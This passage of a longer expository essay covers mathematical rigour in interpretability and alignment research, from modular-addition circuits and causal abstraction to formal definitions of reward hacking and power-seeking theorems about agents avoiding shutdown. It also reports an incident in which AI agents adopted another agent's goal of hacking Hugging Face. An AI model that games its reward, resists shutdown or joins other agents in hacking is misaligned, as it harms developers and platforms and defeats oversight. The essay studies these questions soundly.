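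When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. If nobody had thought of an alternative to the Clock formula, 75% could have seemed like decent support for it.

Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met their test for circular arrangements, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left those algorithms for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since argued for a single abstract description of how networks do the task.

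### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

Numbers modulo 113 form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo every element. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called *S*₅. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. Their order can change the result, so positions on a clock face can't represent *S*₅.

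In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found a candidate algorithm in representation theory, the branch of algebra that studies groups through matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For modular addition, ρ(*a*) can be the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle *wa*, and the trigonometric identities above are the rule for multiplying two such matrices. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 2 cos θ for a rotation by θ. The Clock's score is therefore half the trace of the rotation for *a* + *b* − *c*.

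This suggests that, for any finite group, each answer *c* can be scored by the trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹. If *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The standard representation of *S*₅ uses 4 by 4 matrices, and the trace of each matrix is the number of objects its rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The score for *c* is then the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same position, minus one. The right answer gets 4 and no other answer gets more than 2, because two different rearrangements of five objects can agree on at most three of them.

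According to the acknowledgments, Joe Benton and Sam Marks, neither of whom is an author, saw the connection with representation theory during a conversation at a party, and Marks came up with the core of the algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues found good evidence for it. In their main *S*₅ network, the standard and sign representations accounted for practically all of the input vectors and explained 85% of the variance in the scores. The sign representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Removing the component of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They saw similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures.

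But they did not show in detail how the neurons multiply matrices. They were also surprised that networks learned the standard representation much more often than the standard-sign representation, which is the same size and should have performed better for a given size of weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They plotted the inputs to individual neurons, before the ReLU, and saw that these took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets are the equal-sized blocks that it divides the group into, which here are the rearrangements that send object 5 to position 1, those that send it to position 2, and so on.

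Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement sends 1 to 5. The first rearrangement sends 1 to some position *j*, so the second must send *j* to 5. The neuron receives one number that depends on where the first rearrangement sends 1, and another that depends on which position the second sends to 5. In an example from the paper, the first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position, and the second is the negative of the value for its position, so the two cancel exactly when the positions match. If they don't cancel, the network can rule out every answer that sends 1 to 5. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of positions, it can identify any rearrangement.

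Both accounts fit much of the same evidence because the quantities they use are algebraically related. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset, and the number of cosets of this kind that contain both *ab* and *c* is the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. This number equals the standard trace plus one. A network that counts shared cosets and never multiplies a matrix would therefore also produce scores that match the trace.

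Stander and colleagues therefore looked for predictions that only their account made. A ReLU neuron outputs zero both when the two numbers cancel and when their sum is negative, so it can't distinguish these cases. Their account predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would fix this, even though the network never trained with one. Across 128 networks, the change cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Also as predicted, accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one side's numbers but stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the one-dimensional sign representation.

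Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then argued that both teams had described real patterns in single neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. The coset account specifies that the two numbers cancel when the test succeeds, but not how far they must be from cancelling when it fails, and a network in which they nearly cancelled for many other inputs would perform badly. The matrix account leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

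The missing piece was a set of five evenly spaced vectors in the four-dimensional space of the standard representation. Every matrix in the representation only shuffles these vectors. (For rearrangements of four objects, the equivalent is the four corners of a tetrahedron.) Wu and colleagues found that the networks have neurons for every ordered pair of these vectors, which takes at least 25 neurons. They proved that a neuron's input has this structure exactly when it fits both of the earlier descriptions. Standard-sign is rarer because its smallest such set has ten vectors, which takes at least 100 neurons, and the networks in the earlier papers had only 128.

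### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues judged explanations more strictly than the earlier teams had. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that a good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove that the network is accurate. Running a small network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but that proof is long, and someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the cases.

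In the version Wu and colleagues used, a program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the next best answer in that network, then the most that the real network's differences from it could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the differences can remove at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If they could remove as much as 6, the program counts the input as wrong, even if the real network gets it right. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply compact proofs to explanations found by any other method.

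Gross and colleagues tried the idea on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, and copy whatever they attend to. Testing all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92% over 151 networks. A proof that uses the separate roles of the network's parts has to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than testing every input. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but one of the main ones guaranteed only 70% accuracy, or 35% without a trick for bounding sums more tightly.

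The guarantees fell because the explanation is only approximately true. Each part of the network contains small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that in some cases this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect the same problem in larger networks.

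Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on *S*₅. Their idealized network is so symmetrical that the program can check it on a single input instead of all 14,400. On average, the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

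They then examined the failures and found that the explanation really was wrong for those networks. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all pairs varied, and in others, some pairs were missing. For the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams had described, so nobody could have used those patterns to tell which networks still needed explaining.

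More experiments of the earlier kind might not have revealed it either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results pointed the same way as before. They concluded that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. With proofs, by contrast, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof was clumsy. The 0% guarantee for cosets therefore does not refute the coset account.

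Researchers found the errors in these papers in different ways. Changing the architecture led to the Pizza algorithm, plotting individual neurons led to the coset explanation, and attempting a proof showed which networks nobody understood. More algebra alone would not have produced these findings, but people who didn't know the algebra would have had trouble inventing the candidate algorithms or seeing that two of them predicted the same scores. The discipline of writing proofs seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing representation theory. A team can also get the mathematical knowledge from other people, as Chughtai and colleagues did.

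### Do language models add this way?

These networks were unusually convenient to study because Stander and colleagues could test every input and draw on a well-developed theory of the task, but they still found the project difficult. Mathematics doesn't always supply a candidate algorithm, even for small networks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse than addition because some have no known analytical algorithm.

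Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text, but *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that they use a method similar to that of the small networks. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a direction that tracks the number's size. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b* from the helices for *a* and *b*, and layers 19 to 27 mostly read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fits the model's activations better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions.

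Kantamneni and Tegmark take the *a* + *b* helix as compelling evidence that all three models they studied use the Clock. The work on small networks is a reason for caution, because the Pizza also produces a circular representation of *a* + *b*. The helix shows what the model has computed, but telling the algorithms apart requires knowing how the neurons combined the two inputs, which Chughtai and colleagues also left open.

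In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and concluded that language models solve arithmetic with a much less elegant "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05".

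The two descriptions may be compatible. If a neuron responds to every result ending in 5, its response repeats with period 10, so many such neurons could look like a set of waves when a researcher analyses the whole layer at once. In the dispute over *S*₅, too, both sides turned out to be right about the patterns they had measured. But a rule that covers only the results from 4 to 6 doesn't repeat, and the trigonometry gives no reason to expect it.

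Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also found a mixture of methods. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Computing the last digit is addition modulo 10, so the clock picture is useful for that part of the calculation.

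*Close enough?* (2026) supports that division and adds complications. It reviews evidence that models handle units, tens and hundreds with separate circuits, even when a number such as 347 enters the model as a single token. It also describes Wen and colleagues' error model, in which mistakes on ten-digit sums are usually off by one because noise pushes a carry across the boundary between two digits. A researcher could use this error model to predict which sums a model will get wrong.

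*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like patterns in the number representations of all the language models it examines. However, a linear probe can read the relevant information from those representations only when the model was trained with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. When models learn addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether the waves appear. A clear peak in a Fourier plot is therefore weak evidence that a model uses waves to add. The stronger test is to keep only the waves, then remove only the waves, and measure the effect each time. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) did this and found that five Fourier components were sufficient and necessary, but its models were trained on synthetic modular arithmetic, much like those of 2023.

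*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months and weekdays, even though their cyclic structure would seem to make them the ideal case for the Clock in a real language model.

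## What do precise definitions add to experimental work?

Researchers who disagree about which algorithm a network has learned may also disagree about what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. A precise definition can remove the second disagreement if it is a good one. Mathematicians check a new definition by looking for trivial cases, counterexamples, and things that meet it by accident.

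If we say that a network represents a property whenever some function of its activations gives that property, then practically every property counts. Different inputs usually produce different activations, so some function can recover the input and then calculate anything about it, such as whether its number of letters is prime. Allowing only linear functions would exclude some properties that should count. If a network arranges the days of the week around a circle, its activations determine the day, but no linear probe on that circle can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. A linear probe for plural subjects can also succeed by detecting sentence length, if the sentences with plural subjects happen to be longer.

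Checks like these need no data and little time. Researchers have applied them to several definitions used in alignment research, and not all of the definitions passed.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, and a stochastic policy can leave some choices to chance. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward a proxy, and the agent may do well on it by doing something they don't want. In one racing game, a boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem.

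Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from policy π to policy π′ can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward, so the change looks like an improvement but makes things worse. A pair of proxy and true reward functions is unhackable if no such switch exists.

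Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. In the first, one function is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, so it can't contradict the other. In the second, the functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, so the proxy is as good as the true reward function.

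A smaller version of the paper's example shows why chance matters. A robot can clean the attic and the kitchen. Its owner values both rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean both | 2 | 1 |
| Clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

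Among the first four policies, no switch raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so the pair is unhackable even though the proxy ignores the kitchen. Adding the fifth policy makes the pair hackable, because switching to it from "clean the kitchen" raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot cleans the attic and *q* the probability that it cleans the kitchen. The true value is *p* + *q* and the proxy value is *p*. Raising *p* by 0.1 and lowering *q* by 0.3 raises the proxy value by 0.1 but lowers the true value by 0.2. Both values are weighted sums of the same probabilities. For any two such sums, some small change raises one and lowers the other unless their weights are proportional, in which case the two functions rank policies identically.

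For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues replaced the probabilities with visit counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state and give later steps less weight. The same argument works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts. It also works for any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, so the result still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

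The paper also shows why readers should try the simplest cases. Its abstract states that two reward functions can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This can't be right, because any reward function is unhackable when paired with itself. The theorem in the body correctly allows for equivalent functions. According to another theorem in the paper, if a finite set of policies includes at least two with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent. This fails when the set has exactly two policies. If the first function prefers policy A, the second must either prefer A too, which makes it equivalent, or rank the two policies equally, which makes it trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version, which requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one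 line.

The main theorem implies that a designer cannot leave a few minor terms out of the reward and still have a guarantee covering all policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, and they recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

The theorem establishes only that a harmful switch between policies exists. Training may never make it, so the theorem doesn't predict that a particular model will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also doesn't account for the size of the harm, and it treats the two reward functions symmetrically. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, although no one expects an agent to find such a policy while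 learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also describe experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The definition classes almost every imperfect proxy as hackable, so researchers can't use it to distinguish those five settings from the other four.

Later researchers have tried to make the definition more useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and says a better one should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal, and should specify how low the true reward has to be before the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the learned reward. The learned and true rewards are then hackable only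 if the new policy scores higher than the reference on the learned reward and lower on the true one, which is close to what a developer wants to know.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Under this definition, the network and the algorithm must respond in the same way to matched interventions. For example, the schoolbook method of adding two-digit numbers has a variable that records whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 the variable is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the variable is 0. If we run the method on 27 + 64 but insert the carry from 18 + 11, the answer becomes 81. A network that uses this method should have some part that holds the carry. Copying that part's activations from a run on 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64 should also change the network's answer to 81. Researchers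 measure how often the network's answer after such a swap matches the algorithm's, and call this rate interchange intervention accuracy.

The carry may not be stored in any single neuron, so researchers apply an invertible function called an alignment map to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back. In a common method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, and gradient descent adjusts it to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The general definition also allows other invertible maps, including nonlinear ones.

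Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They proved that if a network solves a task and four other assumptions hold, every algorithm for that task is an abstraction of the network. These are that the possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one; that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer; that every output is still reachable from every layer; and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.

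The map can then work much like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can calculate the algorithm's variables itself and put each one in its own coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of coordinates into activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map does all of the algorithm's computation, so under this definition one network could implement both the Clock and the Pizza, as long as it met the assumptions.

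Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent could find such maps. They trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One candidate algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse, which seems to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

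The same problem appeared in language models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the nonlinear maps also fitted the algorithm to smaller models that had failed to learn it. On untrained models of every size, the maps reached 100%. An untrained model can't do the task, so the perfect score must reflect what the map has learned.

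However, no map got much above 50% accuracy for one of the matching-task algorithms, probably because the maps were too small. And when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this last point in a reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that simple theories of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a program. They accept the unrestricted definition as a minimal notion of implementation, because the map provides a way to control the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's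 behaviour. A good explanation should help predict what happens on new inputs, and a contrived map probably won't. They cite work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that better maps can help. That work used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict how a model would handle variations of a task.

This seems a good reply, and the experiment with new names supports it. But the reply also means that high accuracy on swaps is no longer a sufficient test of an explanation, and researchers have to decide which new inputs the explanation should cover.

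Another natural response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". We wouldn't expect a language model to follow this rule, yet they found a linear map that made one appear to.

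For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records the subject's gender and the second controls the verb, with positive values producing "are". "The man" is at (−3, −1) and "the woman" is at (3, −1), so both produce "is". Suppose we then take the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the feature, and replace the component of "the man" along it with that of "the woman". The activation moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb becomes "are". The difference in gender has changed the verb, although gender doesn't affect the verb in the model's normal computation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

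Their other case is harder to dismiss, because it concerns an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they could not locate the carry in two-digit addition using rotations, but they could locate it with high accuracy using a slightly more flexible linear map. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong evidence against the supposed carry feature but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the paper acknowledges.

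The theory has a similar gap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under matched interventions does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

A definition can also fail by allowing too many answers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a given network's behaviour passes the usual tests.

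They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 consistent sets of labels, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

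They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be calculated as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", among other ways. Their search produced 56 formulas, and they tested two of them by hand on this network. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together the two formulas fitted the network in 159 different ways. Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

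The small task seems to be only part of the reason Méloux and colleagues found so many valid explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so there is little evidence to rule any explanation out. In further experiments, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But larger networks had far more. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

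Recent studies have looked for the problem in more realistic settings. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons that an ordinary analysis would report in a pretrained language model. Alternative circuits are common when the model is uncertain about a question and less common when it answers confidently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different reasonable ways of doing the analysis lead to different circuits, which are not functionally interchangeable.

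An explanation that isn't unique can still be good enough for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Non-uniqueness is more of a problem for someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour by removing the circuit responsible, because another circuit may still produce it. Researchers have already found attention heads in language models that take over when others are removed.

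The identifiability result also affects how to report a finding. Thousands of circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so calling one of them "the circuit for the behaviour" requires an argument that rules out the others. Anyone used to proving existence and uniqueness separately will see the difference between finding a circuit and showing that it is unique, but that difference is easy to lose in a summary of an experiment.

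### Working without a definition of "feature"

Exact definitions are not essential to interpretability research, which has continued without an agreed definition of a feature. Some researchers count only directions as features, while others include circles and curves. Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a feature as a node in a causal graph, which must include both the inputs that set its value and the effect of that value on the output. A probe finds only the connection to the inputs, and a steering vector may find only the effect on the output.

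The disagreement is part of a larger uncertainty about how to divide a network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, explains that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural units. It lists as an open problem that current methods for dividing up networks "lack solid theoretical foundations".

Even so, researchers found the refusal direction, the neurons that respond to plural subjects, and the curve that tracks the length of a line. Sparse autoencoders, which learn long lists of candidate features, also came into use without an agreed definition of a feature. This was possible because individual experiments used narrower definitions. For example, the study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia defined the agreement gap and two scores exactly, so its conclusions about 18 neurons would be the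 same whatever a feature turns out to be.

Defining "feature" too early could have done harm. Some of the first people to interpret neural networks treated the single neuron as the basic unit, an idea with a long history in neuroscience. They then found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If the field had defined a feature as whatever a neuron responds to, each of these unrelated mixtures would have counted as one feature, and the search for directions might have started later. Defining a feature as a direction would have caused similar trouble with the days of the week, which some language models represent as a circle. In both cases, researchers learned what the definition needed to cover by examining networks.

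But leaving a concept undefined is dangerous when someone has to measure it anyway. Levine gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit its users. Nobody defines "benefit", so the developers measure success by time spent on the platform and train the system to increase it. This measure is exact, but content that makes users angry, anxious, misinformed or addicted can score well on it because it keeps their attention.

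Mathematics can't supply the missing definition by itself, because what benefits a person is partly a question for philosophers and economists, as Levine acknowledges. A formula adopted too soon could be as bad a measure of benefit as time spent. For instance, if the developers defined benefit as the rating that users give afterwards, an addicted user might give a high one. A mathematically trained person can look for such cases before the system is built and point out that a rating is not the same as a benefit.

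A concept needs a more careful definition when an optimizer is involved, whether the optimizer is training a model or searching for an explanation of one. The refusal direction came from subtracting two averages, so there was little opportunity for it to pass the later tests by accident. Training the recommender, however, favors anything that raises the score, including things the developers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Distributed alignment search has the same weakness, since gradient descent selects for any map that passes the test, and the test can't show whether the map or the network performs the computation.

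Developers can revise their first definition. Levine describes the development of an AI system as a series of stages that begins with defining the desired behaviour, but failures in use can send developers back to any earlier stage. One of his examples is a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker accepts the proof because it is correct, so someone has to notice the mismatch and change the definition.

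## What does it take to read a theory paper and tell whether it applies to a trained model?

Anyone who wants to use a theorem in empirical work has to find out whether a trained model meets its assumptions, and whether its conclusion is as strong as the paper's title suggests. Titles and abstracts use everyday words like "agent", "power" and "most", so a mathematically trained reader goes back to the definitions with a few questions:

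1. What mathematical object is the theorem about?
2. What do "most" and "almost all" range over, and how much weight does each case get?
3. Which assumptions does the proof depend on?
4. How large are the constants, and does the bound still rule anything out at realistic sizes?
5. What observation would show that the theorem doesn't apply to this model?

The universal approximation theorem implies that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, given enough neurons. The number of neurons needed may be extremely large. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so a trained network can fail at a task without contradicting it.

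"Almost all" needs special care, because the exceptions can include every case that occurs in practice. For example, almost all real numbers are irrational, meaning that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1. But ordinary computer arithmetic uses only rational numbers, so every weight in every trained network is an exception.

### Counting reward functions

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned a version of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

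The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to another, possibly at random. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. The main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where they end up matter.

A small case, adapted from Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, shows how the proof works. A robot can switch itself off or wait. If it waits, it can then go to room A or room B. It stays forever in whichever of the three final states it chooses. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states.

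| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six rows. The proof doesn't need the whole list. In any row where switching off is best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "room A" gives a row where waiting is best, and the swap never turns two different rows into the same row. So whatever the three rewards are, waiting is best in at least as many rows as switching off is.

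The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome records the share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns one set into part of the other, and that neither set shares states with any remaining outcome that could be uniquely best. Then, for every reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In particular, suppose an agent could stay forever in any of several states, which often include shutdown. Then at least as many rearrangements favour ending up outside a given one of these states as favour ending up in it.

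This guarantees only "at least half", although two-thirds of the rows above favour waiting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) improves the bound. In the robot example, we can swap "off" with either room A or room B, so each row that favours switching off has two partners that favour waiting, which raises the bound to two-thirds. With four possible final states, the bound is three-quarters. The paper suggests that perhaps one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

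The theorem gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, so a larger share of rearrangements need not mean a higher probability in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A designer who wants the robot to switch off after work will choose one of the first two rows on purpose. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises this as one of five objections. He argues that such a theorem shows at most that designers have to use some judgement, and that anyone who thinks they will find this difficult needs a separate argument.

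"Power" also has a technical meaning, roughly the average reward an agent could obtain from a state across many possible goals. Optimal agents don't always seek it. Turner's post gives an example in which an agent that cares little about the future has about a 91% chance of doing best by going straight to a dead end. He originally claimed, without conditions, that optimal agents tend to seek power, until Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the mistake.

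### Optimal agents and trained agents

A reader can check all of this with pencil and paper. Judging what the theorem implies about trained agents is harder, because they are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their main conclusions to generalize. Their discussion moves from finite graphs to real-world agents that would generally prevent people from deactivating them.

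Turner later raised a more basic objection, that the theorem treats the reward as the agent's goal. In training, the reward determines how the algorithm changes the network's weights, and the resulting network may pursue something else. For example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

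Counting the functions that fit the training data is also an unreliable way to predict which one training will produce. For the network that learned to add modulo 113, that number has more than 18,000 digits, and almost all of these functions are wrong on most of the pairs left out of training. Training still produced a function that is right on nearly all of those pairs. Training is much more likely to produce some functions than others, and a theorem that weights them equally doesn't account for this.

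Later work has tried to make the theorem apply to trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its condition is, roughly, that changing a goal parameter can redirect the agent's choices. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers the goal an agent learns instead of the reward it trained on. It starts from the set of goals for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, and assumes that training picks one of them uniformly at random. This answers part of Turner's objection, but the addition example is a reason to doubt that assumption.

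Even a realistic theorem would leave much to prove. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also reports that GPT-4o, when told to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research.

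That conversation is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does as an agent. Levine describes the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another agent's goal of hacking the site. We can learn more about trained agents from incidents like this than from counting reward functions, although the incidents don't show how common such behaviour is.

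### Singular learning theory

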